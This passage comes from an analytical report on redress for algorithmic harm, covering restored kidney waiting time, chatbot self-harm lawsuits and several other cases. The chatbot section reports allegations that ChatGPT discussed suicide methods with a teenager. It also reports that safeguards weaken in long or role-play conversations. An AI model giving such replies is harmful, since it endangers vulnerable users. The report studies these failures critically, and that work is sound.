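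### The order to restore waiting time

The network first proposed letting hospitals decide whether to restore the time. Poff (2022), in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate*, explains that the working group expected large hospitals to object to the extra work. Instead, commenters overwhelmingly wanted restoration to be compulsory, so that a candidate's chances would not depend on whether her hospital took part. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* reports that the board unanimously approved a compulsory version in December 2022.

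From 5 January 2023, hospitals had a year to tell every kidney candidate about the policy, search the records of their Black candidates, apply for credit and inform candidates of the result. They also had to attest that they had finished. The committees behind the policy considered requiring each hospital to list the Black candidates it had judged eligible and ineligible, but decided against it because collecting the data would have required another public consultation and delayed the credits. Without those lists, the network had little means of checking whom a hospital had missed.

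To qualify, a candidate needed a test result above 20 with the race adjustment and at or below 20 without it. A change from 22 to 19 counted, but a change from 14 to 11 did not, because that patient's result already met the threshold under the old formula. Hospitals could use any race-neutral equation. The Black man in the example would qualify under the 2009 equation without its multiplier, which gives him 19.2, but not under the 2021 equation, which gives him 20.4.

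The credit could also start before the candidate joined the list, unlike ordinary waiting time based on eGFR. In effect, the network assumed that a correct estimate would have led to an earlier referral. Some committee members objected that late referral affects patients of every race. As a compromise, candidates qualified only if the race adjustment had moved a result across the threshold, which tied the credit more closely to the formula. Meeting this requirement still doesn't prove that a particular patient would have joined the list on the day of the test.

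*1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) states that by 3 January 2024 hospitals had obtained credit for 13,528 patients, and all 230 active kidney programmes had attested that they had finished. The median credit was 1.7 years. Hospitals kept assessing new candidates after the deadline, though in smaller numbers (OPTN, 2024). HealthDay (2026), summarising a study led by Rohan Khazanchi, gives a later total of 21,119 candidates and 51,061 years of credit, an average of 2.4 years each. The median was still 1.7.

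The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of these people had received a kidney by June 2025. Some would have received one without the credit. The study estimates that the policy raised Black candidates' transplant rate by 5.3 per 1,000 listings as soon as it took effect, and that the rate then levelled off. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that transplant rates have begun to fall again in more recent network data. A one-time credit moves people up the queue but doesn't help patients whose doctors never refer them.

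### The effect on other candidates

In its notice to patients, the OPTN promised that nobody's waiting time would decrease. This was true, but a candidate's place in the queue also depends on how long everyone else has waited. When kidneys are scarce, moving some candidates up the queue puts others further back.

Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in the transplant rate for non-Black patients, and white patients still had the highest rate. The total number of transplants grew during the study, which may have hidden a small loss for non-Black patients. Some non-Black candidates probably waited longer than they would have without the policy. They had done nothing wrong, but part of their lead over Black candidates had come from the faulty formula.

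### The patients whom the order missed

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit. Many of the others may have had nothing to claim, for example because they learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed. But some may have lost time that nobody could document.

Obayemi and colleagues studied Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where the network had identified 274 Black candidates for possible credit. The hospital obtained credit for 109. Another 104 had no qualifying test result in its records, 26 had left the list, 26 had already received a transplant and nine had died. Old results may be held by a family doctor, an emergency department or a private laboratory, so the researchers suggest assigning staff to help patients find them. At two other hospitals, 26% and 54% of the patients studied got waiting time back. Boston Medical Center, where Khazanchi works, also notes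 that transplant centres used the policy unevenly.

The order did not compensate people for years on dialysis, and it did nothing for those who had died or never joined the list. Robinson (2024), in *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*, counts at least ten lawsuits against the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that administers the network. One plaintiff, Holt, learned that he was entitled to four years of credit. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, his lawsuit alleges that hospitals took more than a year to recalculate his waiting time.

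UNOS has asked to be dismissed from a proposed class action, arguing that its policy was "silent" about how hospitals calculated kidney function (Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*). That may be a good legal defence, but the network showed that it could forbid the race adjustment when it did so in 2022.

### Why only one group got its losses back

The kidney patients had a body with the authority to order redress. Federal law makes the network responsible for organ allocation criteria, so a single vote bound every kidney programme in the country. Obermeyer and colleagues mention no such body for care management. A company made the algorithm, and each health system decided whom to enrol.

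The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was, if anything, better placed than the transplant hospitals to find the people it had passed over, so missing records do not explain the difference. It held their yearly scores, diagnoses and test results, and could have rescored past patients with the new label and contacted those who would have qualified. The transplant hospitals had to search for old test results that were often somewhere else.

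It is harder to say what the hospital would have owed them. The transplant network could give back the waiting time the formula had taken, but nobody can give back a year of nursing care, and offering a place in the programme now might displace a sicker patient. The hospital could still have offered the people it had missed a medical review to find out who still needed help.

Other patients may soon be in a similar position. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have stopped using race-based tools. L. Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University, who was not involved in the kidney study, has urged them to make similar efforts to repair the harm those tools did.

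## Chatbots and self-harm: safeguards and lawsuits

Families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the deaths of people who had confided in their chatbots. Both companies added safeguards after the first lawsuits, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases. OpenAI denies responsibility, and the cases against it were still pending late that year. No court is known to have decided whether a chatbot company is liable for a user's suicide.

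The transplant network could restore kidney patients' lost waiting time. Nobody can reverse a death, so redress here mostly means compensation, which a family can usually get only by suing or settling.

### What the families allege

Character.AI lets people create characters and talk to them. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October, alleging that his long, intimate conversations with its chatbots had led to his death. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them that year in a deal worth $2.7 billion (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

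Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, as summarised in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, he first used ChatGPT for homework and later told it about his life. His parents allege that it discussed methods of suicide with him and helped him plan his death, which they call "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

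OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also said that he had broken its terms of use and had told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people around him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including a boy who had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both sides' claims could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give harmful replies in between.

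Other cases followed. In early February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined 12 lawsuits as the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. Some of the users were adults, including 23-year-old Zane Shamblin.

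### Crisis messages, classifiers and routing

Developers train chatbots to respond sympathetically to signs of suicidal thinking, refuse to discuss methods and recommend a crisis line. They reward good replies to example conversations, which makes such replies more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Safe replies are harder to ensure in role-play, because a user can present a real intention as part of a story and the chatbot may answer in character.

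A classifier separate from the chatbot can score messages for signs of distress. When the score is high enough, the system may display a crisis message, block a reply or refer the conversation to a human reviewer. In October 2024, Character.AI described a simpler version, a pop-up that directed users to a national helpline when they typed certain phrases about self-harm. A list of phrases will miss people who only hint at what they mean.

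Distress classifiers have the same base-rate problem as the welfare office's fraud classifier. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so 88% of its flags would be mistaken.

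These mistakes do little harm if a flag only brings up a helpline number. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly detected their son's distress, but that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor started an emergency procedure. If so, a more accurate classifier would not have been enough. OpenAI also had to decide in advance what a flag would trigger and whether a person would review it.

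In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would route some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. The company said these models followed its safety guidelines more consistently. But the system has to detect the distress before it can switch models, so any conversation it misses stays with the original model.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

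On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly recommend a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules after many more messages.

One likely reason is that a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. After it has acted as a sympathetic confidant for hundreds of messages, that history may influence its next reply more than its training does. Long conversations also give it more chances to fail. Suppose a model handles each message about suicide properly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Over 200 such messages, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, the chance is still about 18%.

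Real mistakes are probably not independent, since a bad reply stays in the conversation and may encourage another. Not every bad reply is dangerous, either. The arithmetic mainly shows why a success rate measured on single messages can be reassuring but be a poor guide to the risk for someone who talks to a chatbot every night.

In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, 100 times each. They compared the replies with clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the riskiest questions, but the chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. Because the test used single messages, it could not show how any of them would behave after weeks of conversation.

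OpenAI published its own results that October. It judged that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a separate set of long conversations.

This was a large improvement. The failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower than 9%, because OpenAI chose test conversations in which failure was likely. But OpenAI wrote the standard and did the grading. The clinicians it asked to judge replies on mental health agreed only 71–77% of the time, so some of the remaining failures may be matters of opinion. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with newer models, and none of these percentages measures how many people the changes protected.

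### Age estimation and parental controls

Stricter rules for minors require the company to know who is a minor, and children can lie about their age. OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model estimates a user's age from the age they gave and how they use the account, including the times of day they are active. If it estimates that the user is under 18, or can't tell, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings. Adults can remove these settings by sending a selfie or identity document to an outside verification company.

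*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would treat 12 minors as adults and apply the teenage settings to 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people it restricted would be adults.

OpenAI uses the teenage settings when it is unsure of a user's age, which catches more minors but also means asking more adults for a selfie. Adults mistaken for teenagers have a reason to complain, but a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult probably won't, so complaints will mostly reveal the less dangerous error of treating adults as minors.

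The parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or switch off some features. If the system detects signs that the teenager may be in acute distress, trained staff review the case and can alert the parent. The teenager can unlink the accounts, though the parent receives a notice. The controls don't help families who don't know about them, and an alert may not help if the teenager's distress comes from home.

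Character.AI went further in November 2025. It first limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then removed the feature for them, though they could still make videos and stories with characters. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its peers', according to Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It partly withdrew its product because it judged that minors should not have such conversations at all. This avoids the problem of long conversations without requiring the company to detect distress, but only for minors whose age it estimates correctly. Adults can still talk to the characters for as long as they like.

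### Whether the lawsuits produced the safeguards

The order of events was similar at both companies, but OpenAI moved faster after its first lawsuit over a suicide.

| | Character.AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Death | February 2024 | April 2025 |
| Lawsuit | October 2024 | August 2025 |
| First new safeguards after the lawsuit | December 2024: separate model for minors | September 2025: parental controls |
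| Main step in court | May 2025: judge lets most claims proceed | February 2026: judge combines and pauses the cases |
| Later measures on age | November 2025: no open-ended chats for minors | January 2026: age prediction |
| Settlement | January 2026: agreement in principle | None known |

Some safeguards existed before anyone sued. ChatGPT was already recommending helplines, and Character.AI had added its crisis pop-up by the day Garcia filed. The later measures came soon after lawsuits, which was probably not a coincidence, though OpenAI had already been working on some of them. The companies could have been responding to the lawsuits themselves or to the publicity they produced.

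Character.AI may have had several reasons for its limit on minors. It announced the limit five months after the judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, so it may have wanted to prevent further lawsuits. The company itself cited news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. The company may also have decided the product was too dangerous for teenagers.

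The limit could also have been what Pi and colleagues call a strategic concession, made to relieve pressure without accepting responsibility, but it didn't end the families' claims. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that about six weeks after the ban took effect, Character.AI, its founders and Google told the court they had agreed to settle Garcia's case, and that they also settled four others. The cases came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas (AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026)). The terms aren't public, so outsiders can't compare the compensation with the harm.

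In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, because legislators didn't want to discourage companies from making such improvements. California has a similar rule for negligence claims, but its courts allow this evidence in strict product liability claims, which don't require proof of carelessness. The Raines might therefore cite OpenAI's parental controls as evidence that ChatGPT should have had them earlier.

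### Product or speech, causation and immunity

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had become seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, holding that the information in the book was not a product. Chatbot companies want judges to treat their output the same way. They also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits liability for what a chatbot tells people.

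In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected both arguments in Garcia's case, at least for the time being. She treated the Character.AI app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in conversations. She was also "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

The distinction between design and expression is clear for an age check but much less clear for the model. A developer's training choices determine both how the chatbot behaves and what it says, so a claim that the model was too agreeable concerns both its design and its speech. Conway's ruling did not bind other courts, and the case never reached an appeal. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that she dismissed the case after the settlement,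 giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The settlement may have been the best outcome for Garcia, but it left the legal questions unresolved for families who sued later.

OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product. It made that argument in October 2026, when it asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Those cases involve a different harm, but a ruling on that argument could influence the self-harm cases.

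The families also have to prove causation. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which broke the link between the defendant's conduct and the death, but they make exceptions, such as when the death was foreseeable. OpenAI points to Adam Raine's mental health, his life circumstances, and the help he was offered. His parents can answer that a chatbot need not be the only cause, and that OpenAI's system had flagged the danger.

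In 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal case over a murder-suicide while the California cases proceeded. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). A distress classifier creates a record of such knowledge, so a company that monitors conversations gives plaintiffs evidence they would not have against a company that doesn't, much as a published bias audit can help a rejected job applicant.

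Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act could block a claim before a court considers any of this. The 1996 law protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. That covers most social media posts, but a chatbot company's own model writes the replies. Character.AI's case is slightly more complicated because users write many of the character descriptions, but the company did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the lawsuit.

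These questions remain unresolved in the coordinated cases against OpenAI. The judge who combined the cases paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, filed three more lawsuits that it expected to be added to the coordinated cases. One is on behalf of the family of a 15-year-old, and the other two are on behalf of people who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis and who are now recovering.

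### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A right to compensation is worth little if the company can't pay. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

The company's figures suggest that operating costs were a larger problem than the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays 404 Media's account of the chief executive's court declaration. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, but its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month. The company was in trouble even apart from the lawsuits, though they may have scared off investors who would otherwise have covered the losses.

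Character.AI is asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). This generally means the buyer doesn't inherit the seller's debts, and people with unpaid claims must share the proceeds with other creditors. A company called Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and certain other assets. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026. The families who settled in January also had an agreement with Google, which is not at risk of bankruptcy.

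Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data, including children's private conversations. Character.ai has since said, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18, and promised that the buyer would maintain its safety standards. A voluntary safeguard may not survive a change of owner unless a court order or a law requires it.

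### A legal shield for approved safeguards

Some legislators have proposed limiting the liability of developers who meet approved safety standards. The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let state-licensed private bodies certify AI models, and developers could have used that certification as a defence in injury lawsuits. In the US Senate, Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower shield for developers who publish technical details of their models. It would have covered AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work, so it wouldn't have applied to a teenager talking to ChatGPT.

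Supporters of a liability shield argue that lawsuits are a slow and unpredictable way to set standards. Juries may disagree about the same safeguard, and they judge it knowing that someone has died. Developers who can't tell what the law requires may stop their chatbots from discussing suicide at all, which could leave people who find it easier to confide in software with nobody to talk to. If developers had to monitor conversations to qualify for the shield, it could remove their incentive to avoid looking for signs of distress. A standard also applies to every developer, including those too small or poor to be worth suing.

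The Raine case shows the main difficulty. A checklist written in early 2025 would probably have required trained refusals, crisis messages and a monitoring system. ChatGPT had all of these, so OpenAI might have been immune, even though the safeguards became less reliable in the kind of long conversation the case is about. Supporters can reply that a good standard would have required tests of long conversations, but its writers would have had to know about the weakness, which OpenAI publicly described only on the day the family sued. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, which is one way regulators learn what a standard has missed.

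A shield also leaves the people harmed by any remaining failures to bear the losses. American vaccine law deals with this by combining limited liability with a compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose. Since the late 1980s, people injured by most routine vaccines have claimed from this fund without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. Such a fund would be harder to run for chatbots, because no medical test can establish that a conversation contributed to a suicide. Under a weaker shield, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let a family rebut this with evidence, for instance that the company had ignored its own system's warnings.

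Since January 2026, California has required companies that operate companion chatbots to maintain a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users at risk to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue, and complying with the law does not release a company from its other legal duties.

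## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the seven cases, the operator changed its software before anyone with authority decided what it owed the people it had harmed. Medicine has two rows because its two formulas led to different outcomes.

| Case | Harm | Technical fix | Institutional remedy available or sought | Form of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Unlawful debts based on averaged income | Redesigned website and letters | Ruling on legality, withdrawal, repayment | Delay, helped by narrowing |
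| Amsterdam | Needless investigations, unevenly spread | Reweighted training data | Ending the project | Delay |
| Meta's housing ads | Audiences skewed by race and sex | Variance Reduction System (VRS) | Court ruling on discrimination, damages | Narrowing |
| Hiring tools | Unequal or mistaken rejections | Models adjusted to even out pass rates | Binding audit standards, discrimination claims | Narrowing |
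| Social media | Wrong removals, missed violations | Classifiers, later language models | Human review and appeals | Replacement, partly reversed in 2020 |
| Medicine: care management | Sicker Black patients passed over | Model retrained to predict health as well as cost | Medical review of patients it had missed | None shown, as nobody is known to have sought a remedy |
| Medicine: kidney transplants | Black patients set back in the queue | Equation without race | Restored waiting time | Short delay |
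| Chatbots | Deaths after conversations about suicide | Crisis messages, age prediction, retrained models | Lawsuits, compensation | None clear, as lawsuits continued |

The cases also differ in who set the standard for the fix and in what people already harmed received.

| Case | Who chose the compliance metric | What the fix achieved | What people already harmed received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Nobody formally; the Ombudsman relied on the department's figures | Made it easier to enter actual pay, but averaging continued | Refunds and two settlements |
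| Amsterdam | The city | Reduced one bias in testing; others appeared in the pilot | Nothing reported |
| Meta's housing ads | Meta and the Justice Department | Met its targets, but ads reached fewer people | Nothing |
| Hiring tools | Lawmakers and regulators | Evened out pass rates in tests, less reliably among real applicants | Nothing so far |
| Social media | The platforms | More wrong removals or more missed content in 2020; fewer errors in 2026 by Meta's count | Reinstated posts, mostly for those who could appeal |
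| Medicine: care management | Researchers, with the manufacturer | Removed 84% of the bias in a test | Nothing reported |
| Medicine: kidney transplants | The transplant network | Ended the race adjustment | Waiting time for 21,119 candidates |
| Chatbots | The companies | Better replies in OpenAI's tests | Settlements with some families; other cases pending |

The medicine and chatbot cases fit the definition of substitution least well. Within months of correcting its formula, the transplant network ordered hospitals to restore patients' waiting time, and families kept suing chatbot companies regardless of what safeguards the companies added. In the other five cases, a technical fix took time or attention that could have gone to an institutional remedy.

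### How a measure narrows the harm

Once everyone accepts a number as the test of a fix, they tend to equate the harm with what that number measures. Meta's targets count impressions, so an ad could meet them while reaching far more men than women. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of campaigns against 40 algorithms, similarly argues that repairs in general correct flaws "often defined in terms of narrowly scoped measures" and keep the algorithm running.

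Ferrara proposes testing a model for discrimination by training a second model to guess a person's group from explanations of the first model's decisions, which list how much each feature contributed to each score. If the second model guesses better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently, even if it passes the same share of each group. An auditor could use this test to find discrimination that an impact ratio misses, but a rejected applicant would still not know whether the tool had misjudged her.

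The chatbot cases fit this pattern least well. OpenAI can report better test results for a newer model, but people can recognise a teenager's death as a harm without statistics, and the test results don't determine whether his parents have a claim. Similarly, a Robodebt recipient with payslips could show that her debt was wrong without any statistics.

How harm is measured matters most when nobody can see the harm by looking at one person, as with housing ads and the care-management algorithm. Only a comparison between groups reveals these harms, so whoever chooses the comparison strongly influences what counts as a harm.

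### Control over the measure and the data

Amsterdam, the social media platforms and OpenAI all chose the measures they used to judge their own fixes. Operators often prefer measures they do well on. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) quotes an Australian government report for 2019–20, the year Robodebt ended. In it, the agency reported processing 1.3 million unemployment claims in 55 days, a volume that normally took two and a half years.

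Speed matters to claimants waiting for money, but perhaps less than officials expect. In one of the study's experiments, 402 Americans chose between imaginary AI systems for deciding welfare claims. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, but cared nearly as much about wrongful rejections. In a British experiment, non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to let AI decide, even though they were paid for accurate guesses. Officials who have never claimed benefits could easily make the same mistake, though the participants were not officials.

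Of these cases, New York's hiring law least supports the idea that operators control the metric, because lawmakers chose the impact ratio. Employers still kept much of the control, since they decide whether the law covers their tool, and some paid for an audit and then withheld it. Meta likewise had to agree on its targets with the government, but its reviewer worked from totals that Meta supplied. Control over the data can therefore matter as much as the choice of measure.

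Controlling the measure and the data doesn't always lead to evasion. Amsterdam controlled both, but its public promises before the pilot left it little room to choose a favourable number afterwards.

### Why past victims get left out

Retraining a model changes its future decisions, but past decisions stand until somebody reopens them. Searching for past mistakes also identifies people to whom the operator may owe something. An operator therefore has practical and financial reasons to improve the system and leave old decisions alone. Robodebt recipients got their money back because of litigation and legal advice, years after the website had improved.

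The kidney case is the clear exception, because the transplant network ordered hospitals to look for the people who had lost time. Facebook may have found past errors in bulk too, since it once restored hundreds of thousands of posts without any appeals.

The transplant network's simple eligibility test left out some people with a reasonable claim, but it meant hospitals did not have to prove what would have happened to each patient. A narrow test like this can make a remedy practical for thousands of people.

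### From legitimacy to accuracy

Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to giving every welfare applicant a suspicion score, and the city responded by making the scores more equal. In Australia, attention shifted from whether averaging was lawful to complaints about letters and a website. Operators have reason to prefer questions about accuracy, because their engineers can work on them while the system stays in use.

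The dispute over kidney function fits this pattern least well. Critics objected to sorting patients by race at all, and they won even though some defenders of the old formula argued that it was more accurate. It probably helped that medical societies and the transplant network made the decision, since neither was selling the formula. The defenders still had a point, because an inaccurate estimate also harms patients, and accuracy is a distraction only when it would not affect whether the system should exist.

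People who challenge a system can also return the dispute to whether its use is legitimate. Pi and colleagues describe how teachers in Houston sued over software that rated them by their pupils' results. The school district said the method was a trade secret, which made it hard to prove the ratings wrong. The teachers argued instead that the district had denied them due process. In a 2017 settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they had no way to challenge.

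### Outcomes in 43 disputes

Houston is one of the 43 disputes in the study by Pi and colleagues, who looked for cases in which identifiable people made concrete demands of an identifiable organisation. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which returned 296 results. They also drew on news coverage, on the 40 cases of Johnson and colleagues, and on 48 from *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), by Richards, Benn and Zilka. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They excluded manifestos and general online complaints, and stopped adding cases when they learned nothing more from new ones about how such disputes work.

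One researcher coded all 43 cases, and two others each coded half of them independently. They disagreed about 12, mostly because the first coder had missed a source, and resolved the differences by discussion.

Pi and colleagues found six kinds of response from the organisations under challenge:

- **Denying responsibility.** Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", which Cooper and colleagues would call using the computer as a scapegoat.
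- **Denying or playing down the harm.** An executive at an American eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot.
- **Restricting who can bring a challenge, or where.** Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York.
- **Justifying the algorithm.** Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, called an algorithm for grading school-leavers "robust".
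- **Avoiding scrutiny.** A developer's confidentiality agreements stopped elected officials in Missouri from telling residents about a planned data centre.
- **Conceding a little, or delaying.** Amazon continued its monitoring of French warehouse workers while it appealed against a fine for it.

The study did not record whether a technical change had taken the place of another remedy, so it can't show how common substitution is. But its appendix codes the outcome of each dispute, and the codes give these totals:

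| What happened to the system | Individuals received redress | No individual redress coded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Repaired | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Neither | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 7 | 36 | 43 |

Policy or institutional reform occurred in 15 disputes, sometimes along with the other outcomes. Another 13 had produced only a symbolic response, had led to no change, or had not yet reached a result.

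So 21 systems changed, but people received compensation or a corrected decision in only five of those disputes. This overstates the gap between repair and redress, because at least three of the other 16 projects never went into operation and had few or no victims to compensate. These were a New Zealand model for predicting child abuse, Apple's plan to scan users' photos, and the Missouri data centre.

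Some codes are also doubtful or out of date. The appendix lists compensation in a dispute over McDonald's wages, although its summary describes the case as ongoing. It lists no compensation for Character.AI, which agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families.

Redress was more common where the system changed (5 of 21 disputes) than where it did not (2 of 22), so the totals don't support the idea that changing a system usually takes the place of redress. But the numbers are small, and many disputes in the second group were unresolved. Most of the changed systems were withdrawn, which is itself an institutional remedy. Only five were repaired, too few to show much about what happens after a technical fix.

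Redress for individuals and repair of the system often happen separately because they depend on different conditions. According to Pi and colleagues, individuals tend to get redress when they can trace a clear harm to a particular organisation. Systems tend to change when a coalition applies pressure and the operator has an acceptable alternative. A person with a strong claim may therefore win money while the operator keeps software it can't easily replace, and a public campaign may end the use of a system without identifying the people the system harmed.

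Operators can also use either compensation or changes to the system to avoid providing the other. Arkansas gave some people back pay while resisting an audit of its home-care algorithm. The eating disorders charity suspended its chatbot after critics exposed its harmful advice, but the appendix records no compensation for users who received that advice.

In Britain, a single decision both withdrew the automated system and corrected individual results. In August 2020, a grading algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had assigned for A-levels, the qualifications universities use to select students. After protests, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' grades. It could do this within days because teachers had already assessed every pupil. Few operators have such a complete set of alternative decisions ready.

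### Why some fixes worked

The rules that Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published in *Nature* in 2008 help explain why some technical fixes prevented more harm than others. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

1. The technology must largely contain the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by relatively clear and uncontroversial criteria.
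3. Research is most likely to help decisively when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccines with the teaching of reading. The protection a vaccine gives depends mostly on the vaccine itself, so it works even in a badly organised health system. Nobody has found an equivalent for reading, where results depend on teachers, training and schools, and experts still disagree about methods.

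The care-management case met all three rules fairly well. The algorithm's developers had trained it to predict the wrong thing, so changing the label addressed the cause directly. Counting chronic illnesses was a reasonably clear way to check the result, and the rest of the model already worked. VRS also acted on a direct cause, the bids that help decide who sees an ad, and built on an existing auction. It did less well on the second rule because, as Meta acknowledged, the choice of benchmark needed more discussion.

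Robodebt's new website failed the first rule because the fault was in the calculation. Smart Check failed the second because its four measures of fairness produced conflicting results, and nobody established why the bias had reversed. In content moderation, a better classifier can make real progress on scams because people mostly agree on what a scam is, but they often disagree about satire. Chatbot safeguards are hard to judge for a similar reason, since even the clinicians OpenAI consulted often disagreed about the chatbot's replies.

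Rules like these are easy to fit to cases whose outcomes are already known, and seven cases can't test them. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) treat them as a procedure for screening technologies within a wider process of choosing and making policy. An operator would have to use them this way, before knowing whether the fix would work.

The rules also apply only to reducing a problem, not to repairing damage. Vaccines are Sarewitz and Nelson's best example of a technological fix, yet the United States still needs a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines.

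### The case against relying on institutions

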